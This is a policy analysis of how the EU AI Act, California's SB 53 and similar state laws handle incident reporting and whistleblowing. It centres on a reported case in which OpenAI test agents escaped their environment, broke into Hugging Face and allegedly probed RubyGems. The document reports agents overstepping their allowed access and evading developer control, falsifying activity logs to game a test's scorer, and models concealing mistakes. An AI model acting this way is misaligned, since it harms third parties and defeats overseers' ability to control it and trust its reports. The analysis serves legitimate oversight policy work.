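The Code sets the deadlines for general-purpose models, since Article 55 gives no number of days. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, according to Hennis. A developer that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying.

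| Consequence | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights duties | 15 days | 15 days |

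These deadlines are outer limits, and Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a likely causal link between its system and the incident. The Article 73 deadline runs from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The Code's deadline runs only from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and the Code allows for "exceptional circumstances". A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report long after an incident without missing a deadline. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 19 or 20 July, so its five-day deadline would have fallen on 24 or 25 July, although staff had seen agents misbehaving since May.

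Under the Code, developers submit an initial report by the deadline in the table, an updated report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted corrective measures, so the developer has a good deal of control over when the final report is due.

In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, as MLex (2025) recorded. It follows the Code, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the information it requires:

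1. the start and end dates, or the best available estimate
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement
6. what the developer has done or intends to do
7. what the developer recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed
9. related patterns from the developer's monitoring, including near misses

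This is much more than California's four items, but the initial report need only cover items 1 to 7. The root cause, which a panel would probably most want to know, can come months later. The developer gives all of this "to the best of their knowledge" and notes what it does not yet know. Act legal would also expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

Article 73 has a simpler sequence, in which the provider can submit an incomplete report before the complete one. The provider must investigate the incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Code's reporting commitment has no equivalent restriction, though signatories must keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September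 2026 policy brief, recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers have to preserve.

Fines for breaching the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026).

### The report on Hugging Face

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to the same article in support of nearly the opposite view, that the breach arguably fell outside the definition of a reportable incident because it caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. HSF Kramer was more cautious in July, when the answer still depended on facts under investigation.

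Personal data is probably the most plausible basis for bringing the breach within Article 3(49). Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and unauthorised access to personal data can breach data protection law even when it is accidental, as HSF Kramer explains. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it was still assessing whether the attack had affected partner or customer data. Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU, but that does not show that anyone's personal data was exposed. If the Commission applied the draft guidance's "large scale" test here too, a few stolen records would not be enough. Harm to property looks like a weaker basis, because although Hugging Face had to replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, it found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

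The conclusion that future incidents may not have to be reported is easier to accept. This breach had an identifiable victim with customers in the EU, and the victim noticed it. OpenAI also described only one of the two models as pre-release. If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the EU market, the testing exemption would be harder to invoke. A future break-in might involve only an unreleased model and a target with no European customers. It could reveal just as much about what such models can do, but the developer might have no duty to tell the AI Office.

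OpenAI may have reported without being sure that it had to. Hennis suggests that a company might do so because the Code states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", and that a narrow reading of the reporting rules would have seemed inconsistent with OpenAI's public promises to disclose more. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* states that the filing concerned Hugging Face and that OpenAI did not report the German-language wiki. Hennis takes the filing to concern the wiki, but Euractiv is more likely to be right, since it was in direct contact with the Commission about OpenAI's reports. According to Hennis, the Commission has given neither the date of the filing nor its legal basis, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

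Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and demanded more. GovAI adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

### The missing report on RubyGems

Independent researchers, not OpenAI, made the RubyGems incident public. They alleged in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. On 18 September, Euractiv reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI,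 but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report.

The known facts don't establish that OpenAI broke the rules, although Euractiv's headline implies that it did. On OpenAI's account, there was no harm to report. The researchers describe agents attempting something dangerous, but an attempt that causes none of the harms listed in Article 3(49) is at most a near miss. OpenAI would have had a duty to report only if the agents had caused one of those harms, or perhaps a breach serious enough for the Code's cybersecurity category.

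OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, apparently its most serious, but not the other two. Euractiv infers from this that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, which is a reasonable guess. But OpenAI may also have reported the Hugging Face incident because the victim had already gone public, or it may not yet have worked out what happened at RubyGems. One filing is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

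### The developer's discretion and the case for a high threshold

Under the AI Act, the developer first judges whether harm was serious, whether its model plausibly contributed and whether the testing exemption applies. If it decides any one of these in its own favor, it can send nothing. The AI Office can demand documents, and the Code requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can produce them on request, but the Office first has to know that there is something to ask about. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues more broadly that developers take positions on what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the scientific panel's experts raised concerns in October that many incidents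 may go unreported.

Regulators can also hear about an event in other ways. The Code requires signatories to tell users and other companies about any channels for reporting directly to the AI Office. HSF Kramer notes that victims may also have reporting duties. An organisation that suffers a personal data breach generally has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, and operators covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, must give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours. But these notices go to other authorities, and the victim may not know that an AI model was responsible.

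There are good reasons not to make developers report everything. Agents do unexpected things constantly, and an office with a few dozen safety staff could miss a serious case among thousands of trivial ones. Companies also worry about legal exposure. In principle, a report is not an admission, but Act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Since the Hugging Face breach became public, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI over it, and the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. Neither step seems to have resulted from the report to the AI Office, but a company's lawyers would consider both before sending another report.

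Reporting duties can also discourage thorough testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to test less rigorously, or not at all, if a duty arises only when they carry out a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment. OpenAI had switched off some of its models' safety filters for the Hugging Face test to measure the models' full hacking ability. A company that expected to have to report every surprise to regulators might choose a less demanding test, which would reveal less about the model.

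These arguments weigh against requiring a full report within five days for every escape, but less against a lighter duty. Arnold and Llerena, writing mainly about American law, suggest periodic reports in which companies could anonymise and aggregate events, with a simple notice where a detailed report would hinder the response. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, and trial "safe harbor" arrangements that reward early candour. If the researchers are right about what the agents attempted at RubyGems, such a rule would have required OpenAI to report the attempt, but only after noticing it.

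## Judging whether an event must be reported in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws' reporting duties apply to a developer's most capable models, whether or not it has released them. The question of whether the law covers an escaped test model, which lawyers dispute in the EU, therefore rarely arises. It is harder to judge whether an event meets the laws' harm requirements. Agents can escape their developer's control and break into another company without causing the harm that California requires for a report.

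California's law is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's is the RAISE Act, and Illinois's is SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as modelled substantially on the other two. All three laws define "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena, so this section uses California's wording for all of them.

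### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
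4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception

A risk is "catastrophic" if there is a foreseeable and material chance that a frontier model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

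The first three kinds require actual harm. If thieves copied the weights of a developer's most dangerous model, the developer would have no duty to tell California until someone got hurt. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, expects a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights. The part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers has a slightly wider version of the first kind, under which property damage is enough.

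The reporting duty falls on frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. California encourages but does not require reports of incidents involving smaller models. Outsiders usually can't check how much computing power was used to train a model, so in practice the developer also decides whether a model is covered.

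### Deadlines, contents and penalties

A developer in California must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police instead of Cal OES.

New York and Illinois both allow 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois also requires a report within 24 hours when danger is imminent, and its ordinary reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. But Illinois developers don't have to report anything yet. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date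 for large developers' core duties, including incident reporting.

The deadlines also start at different moments. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. A company could claim that it hasn't discovered an incident while its lawyers are still debating whether the event qualifies, and the Illinois wording leaves less room for that claim. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 19 or 20 July. If the breach had qualified and the clock had started then, a report would have been due by 3 or 4 August in California, or by 22 or 23 July under a 72-hour rule.

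California requires only four short items in a report, and a developer that later learns more may amend the report but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena list what readers would want to know about the Hugging Face breach, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, and how much effort it took to stop them. A developer could leave all of this out and still file a complete report.

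Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty for them. The EU's maximum penalty is 3 per cent of turnover, which would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue.

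Large developers must also send Cal OES periodic summaries of risk from internal use, and Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes a similar duty in Illinois. Because these summaries don't depend on an incident, they could in principle warn officials earlier than any incident report. But they can only cover risks the company has assessed, so a summary won't mention agents leaving each other messages in a software store if nobody at the company has thought about that.

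The summaries are also harder to share. Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and SB 53's provision for forwarding incident reports to other parts of government does not mention them. Arnold and Llerena find this kind of restriction confusing, because assessments of internal use are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters for national security.

### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face breach

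Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face breach, and the known losses were far below $1 billion, so the first three kinds of incident don't apply. The agents had plainly got out of OpenAI's control, but loss of control, the third kind, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

That leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena went through its elements in July and concluded that the breach might satisfy one or more of them, but it was far less clear whether it satisfied all of them.

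They were unsure whether the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but perhaps they had just used every means available to solve the task. Nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The METR and Redwood investigators later found that some agents had falsified their own activity records and that the agents mainly wanted to trick the test's scorer. With this stronger evidence, this element now looks satisfied or close to it. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that small falsifications did not subvert its monitoring, particularly as the company wasn't running its reasoning monitors on these tests.

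SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. Mission Local summarises the law as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation", which makes the exclusion too broad and would rule out the breach. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company. They think the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion, which seems right. The exclusion would cover an exercise that invites a model to deceive its overseers. This is sensible, because researchers would otherwise have to consider filing a report whenever a test elicited the deception they were looking for.

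The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking ability raises the potential consequences of an agent's actions, but point out that most improvements in AI models do the same. They also consider a breach with limited financial loss and no injuries to be far from the mass harm in the statute. On the other hand, SB 53's list of dangerous conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and around 700 agents did both together. But the risk must still be one of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring an increase. A developer that doesn't want to report will therefore nearly always have a defensible argument that this element isn't met.

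Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the definition requires a developer to know whether a model deceived it, or whether an incident points to greater danger, before it has to report anything. Finding this out often takes a thorough investigation, and incident reporting is meant to produce that kind of information.

Another of OpenAI's published cases, in which models wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes, seems to fit the deception category better than the breach does. Concealing mistakes is a fairly ordinary way of deceiving the developer, and it happened in training, outside any test meant to provoke it. But it is doubtful that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and because it had no victim, no outsider could have raised the question.

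### The August hearing

On 10 August a state committee on privacy and consumer protection held a hearing on the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation came out later that month, so Cal OES had less evidence of deception than exists now. The agency might well reach the same conclusion today, because the new evidence is stronger for deception than for catastrophic risk.

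Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed, and added, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Because the threshold is so high, a company that follows the law and one that ignores it may both file nothing for years, so Cal OES can't use the number of reports to tell which companies are complying.

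Critics had expected this. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The state's response to the breach roughly fits that description, since Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation after the companies had made the breach public. Illinois may do better, because it will require independent audits of large developers. According to Skadden, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and explain each deviation. Failure to report an incident that should have been reported would presumably count as a deviation.

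Cal OES defended the threshold in a statement to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for ordinary incidents, since an emergency services office has little use for a notice each time someone steals an AI company's customer list. But the legislators were asking about a rarer kind of incident, in which a developer's own models attacked another company without anyone telling them to.

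Changing what counts as a "critical safety incident" in California takes a new act of the Legislature, so the governor's office was only partly right about incident reporting when it replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the statute doesn't require it to review the definition of "critical safety incident". Cal OES can't change that definition either, because it can make regulations on incident reporting only to accept equivalent federal rules in place of the state's.

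State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the breach would have been covered by SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener has an obvious interest in making that claim, but SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, which might have given someone other than OpenAI a reason to ask about the message board.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) offers a better defence of a light law, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against telling developers how to build their models, but it gives weaker support to a high reporting threshold, because incident reports are one of the main forms of transparency that such a law is supposed to provide.

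### What an outsider could report

Illinois must set up a channel for reports from the public, as California has done, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In California, Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

SB 53 provides for the same four items whoever files the report, and outsiders will often struggle to provide two of them. On 16 July, for example, Hugging Face could have given Cal OES the date and an excellent description from its own logs. But it did not know whose model had attacked it, so it could not have said whether the attack involved a developer's internal use. To explain why the event qualified, it would have had to show that the agents had deceived a company it had not yet identified.

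Five days later, OpenAI publicly named the developer and disclosed that this was an internal test. The evidence of deception became public only in late August, with the outside investigation. The researchers who studied the wiki and the public web scans were in a similar position to Hugging Face. They could show where agents had been and when, and sometimes whose they were, but had little way of knowing what the agents had hidden from their developer.

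Outsiders are better placed to report physical harm. A hospital would know about injuries and a utility about damage to its equipment, although either might have trouble tracing the cause to an AI model. Only the deception category could lead to a report before anyone gets hurt, but the developer, its staff and its invited guests hold almost all the facts needed for such a report.

An outsider with an incomplete case might still want to file, because a dated account in Cal OES's records could be useful if the developer later reports or denies the same event. But SB 53 gives no instructions for handling an event below the threshold. Reports of critical safety incidents are also exempt from public records requests, so someone who wants other victims to recognise the same pattern should also publish the evidence, as the web researchers did.

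### Proposals to change the definition

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models in training and testing. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as saying the framework should "be amended to expand safeguards".

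This would fill a gap, since SB 53 requires a transparency report on a model only when the developer makes it available to others. It would do less for incident reporting, because the existing reporting duty already covers unreleased models, though it might not cover a model partway through training if the developer has not yet used 10²⁶ operations. If California had made only this change before July, OpenAI could still have argued that the breach did not show materially increased catastrophic risk.

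Arnold and Llerena would lower the threshold. They propose that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even if nobody is harmed. Because "loss of control" and "deception" are hard to prove, they would also require reports of events that would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. These include events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach would meet all three criteria.

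The weakness of this proposal is that the developer would still have to judge whether an event was "unexpected". A company that has watched its agents misbehave for months may sincerely no longer find it surprising. Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency a narrow power to make rules, so that it could specify which events count and drop the ones that have become well understood. They would add investigative powers for cases where officials learn only after a serious event which details they need. Together, these powers would leave less to the developer's interpretation, though neither would help with an incident the developer never noticed. The existing definition could then trigger longer and more burdensome reports.

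In September, Newsom used State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to direct a state agency to make recommendations on several changes to the law by 16 November. One change was to widen the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The state thereby came close to conceding that the existing definition had missed them. The agency's report, published on 18 November, recommends expanding incident reporting, requiring independent testing and giving the state power to order the shutdown of dangerous models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

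No amendment had passed by late November. Newsom signed two related bills in September, but they concern the organisations and auditors that may assess AI systems. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wanted Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers. If California changes its definition, New York and Illinois would still have to amend theirs separately. Until they did, the same event could be reportable in one state and not in the others.

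SB 53 uses the term "loss of control" without defining it. The term's exact meaning currently matters little in practice, because a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury. If the Legislature amends the law to remove that requirement but leaves the term undefined, developers will have to decide whether an agent is out of control when it ignores one instruction or posts to a website it was told to avoid.

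A wider definition would also give Cal OES more reports to sort. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also urges the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. These two aims conflict somewhat. Cal OES probably has very little to triage now, but OpenAI disclosed six cases on a single day in September, and the UK's government tester counted 19 unsanctioned actions in one set of tests. If events like these became reportable, Cal OES would need a way to identify the few that need same-day action, and under the present rules it might have only a date and a short statement for each.

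## Establishing which employees may speak, about what and to whom

Some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board weeks before the Hugging Face breach, when no outsider could have. Whether they could safely have told a public office depends on four questions:

1. Who is speaking, and what is their relationship to the developer?
2. What does the disclosure concern?
3. Who receives it?
4. What must the speaker reasonably believe?

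A disclosure can lose its protection because of who makes it, what it is about or who receives it. The rules differ between California and the EU, and a bill in Congress would add a third set.

### SB 53's protection for safety staff

California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to punish a "covered employee" for certain disclosures. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, nobody yet knows how many people that includes. A court could limit the definition to the safety team, or to the few members of that team who work on catastrophic risks. It could also extend the definition to everyone in information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights.

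The employer must also be a frontier developer. In January 2026 the Institute could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. The list has probably grown since, but staff at a company below the computing threshold have to rely on California's general law.

A covered employee may disclose that the developer has violated SB 53, for example by not reporting a critical safety incident, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The incident rules' threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident also applies here. The whistleblower rules are slightly wider than the incident rules because they cover any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, including smaller ones.

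The Institute worries that this threshold will discourage people from speaking, since the harm from a new kind of failure is very hard to estimate in advance. A danger of 49 deaths would not meet it. A danger of several hundred deaths spread over separate incidents, or of a huge cyberattack that a person had told the model to carry out, might not meet it either. What happened to Hugging Face was far below the threshold, so an employee who had predicted it exactly in June would have qualified only if they also had good reason to think that the same behaviour could do far more damage.

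SB 53 can protect an employee who discloses a danger before any harm occurs, because the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. The San Francisco Public Press overstated the law's limits in December 2025 when it listed SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs, although three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that an employee would need a crystal ball. The standard is lower than that, but she is right that few people could put a casualty figure on something that has never happened.

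Under SB 53, covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits Cal OES, even though developers send their own incident reports there. The Institute doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The list also omits journalists and AI risk panels, so a safety tester in San Francisco who wrote directly to a member of the UN panel could not rely on the law's protection.

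Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. They must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation and share disclosures with their officers and directors every quarter, excluding any who are accused in the disclosure. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone with a sincere but thinly supported concern could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them. The Institute thinks companies could often identify the employee, because few people might have access to the relevant information, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies to try.

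An employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the disclosure. A judge can award attorney's fees and temporarily halt the retaliation with an order that stays in force during an appeal.

Lawyers disagree about whether employees can seek damages under SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that covered employees may do so, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the statute for lacking compensatory and punitive damages. The whistleblower section doesn't expressly provide for either, but it preserves remedies under other state laws. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000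 for retaliation, according to the Institute, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

### How the covered group became smaller

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned also favoured covering contractors and third parties. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the protection to employees in safety roles. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes made "to address opposition concerns".

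Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and his office would not say who had taken part. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, gave the fullest explanation. Gandhi said that companies feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets, and that if the law protected more people, more might use it unfairly. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy had backed an early draft but criticised the final version.

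Out of Control's *More on SB 53* objects that the provisions have serious side effects and that California already protected whistleblowers well.

The trade secrets argument seems weaker than it first looks, because a contractor who reported in confidence to the attorney general would not be publishing anything. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and officials must consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. Lawmakers could have given contractors the same confidential route. The argument about quality is stronger, since safety staff are usually better placed to judge a danger, but they don't always see it first. At OpenAI in July, the people responding to a software outage discovered that someone or something had taken control of the store.

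### What California's general whistleblower law adds

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that they are disclosing a violation of the law. They can report it to any government or law enforcement agency, including Cal OES, to a manager, or to a colleague with power to investigate. SB 53 expressly preserves this right, so an employee outside the safety team is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53, even if they aren't protected when reporting a danger.

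SB 53 gives employees several new kinds of violation to report. The Institute lists unreported critical safety incidents, misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failures to follow the company's own published safety framework. The last may be the most useful. If a large developer promises in its framework to halt any test in which agents leave their environment, an employee who sees such a test continue can report a breach of state law. Employees have less to report if the framework is vaguer.

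The high threshold for incident reports has the opposite effect. If Cal OES was right that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable, an employee could not have pointed to a rule that OpenAI broke by not reporting it to the state. An employee who reasonably believed the breach was reportable would still have been protected, but might not have wanted to test that protection in court.

Covered employees may also use the whistleblower hotline that the attorney general runs under the general law. The Institute says outside channels have no confidentiality requirement, but according to the Assembly committee, officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review. Under another state law, SB 497, punishing someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure is presumed to be retaliation, though the employer can rebut this.

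Section 1102.5 still does not protect contractors or reports of dangers that break no law. New York's general whistleblower law is broader on both points, and the state relies on it to protect AI company staff.

### The EU directive and Article 87

Article 87 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, applies the EU's general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, to breaches of the Act. The directive sets minimum standards that each member state writes into its own law, so in practice an employee relies on a national statute, such as Ireland's or France's.

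The directive covers a much larger group than SB 53. It protects current and former workers, job applicants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees, along with people who work under contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects anyone who helps a whistleblower, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation at work. The Institute considers SB 53's omission of family members a serious gap, because in the Bay Area both partners in a couple often work in AI.

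A disclosure must concern a breach of EU law. This includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it, breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts to conceal a breach. A danger alone is not enough, but Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, so a company may be in breach simply because it ignores a serious danger.

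The dispute about whether the AI Act covers models still in testing also matters here, because if it doesn't, an alarming event in a test may not be a breach. But a whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the directive. An employee who accepts the Commission's reading of the Act probably has such grounds, even though a leading lawyer disagrees with that reading.

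Employees can report inside the company or go straight to a national authority or an EU body such as the AI Office. The directive doesn't clearly cover a private message to a member of the scientific panel. It does protect people who go public, which SB 53 does not, but only if one of these conditions applies:

- They have already reported to an authority, and it took no appropriate action within three months (six in justified cases).
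- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, perhaps because someone might destroy the evidence.

If the employer then punishes the person, it has to prove that it had other, justified reasons. The directive leaves the size of any fine to the member states.

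### The federal bill

No U.S. federal law specifically protects private-sector staff who warn about AI. The best-developed proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties.

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, in any state and at companies of any size. They could disclose three kinds of problem: a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. They would need only a reasonable belief that what they were disclosing was one of these problems. They could take it to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency,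 any member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company.

Under the U.S. Senate text, an employee would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Employees who won would get their jobs back, double back pay and compensation for their legal costs.

The bill went to the Senate's labour committee, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a tracker updated in June 2026, recorded no later action. Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows no votes on the House version either. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the labour committee's chairman in support of the bill.

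In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The House passed its defence bill in July, but a 50–46 vote in the Senate failed to bring its own version to the floor, POGO (2026) reported in September. That was probably the amendment's best chance of a vote, though negotiators could still add it when they merge the two versions.

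A third possible source of protection is the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft with its own section against retaliation. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so safety staff in California might lose its protection while gaining the federal one.

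Bills lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors have to start again. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats will hold the majority in that Congress, taking it from Republicans. Grassley's bill has sponsors in both parties, so the change of control may matter less to it than the lost time.

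The most detailed list of proposed changes comes from Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They support the bill and would like it to:

- cover outside evaluators to whom a developer has given access under a written agreement
- cover violations of state AI laws such as SB 53
- protect people who go public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent
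- count company shares explicitly in double back pay
- treat action against someone's immigration status as retaliation
- forbid agreements that discourage disclosures
- presume retaliation within 90 days, as California does
- allow fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue

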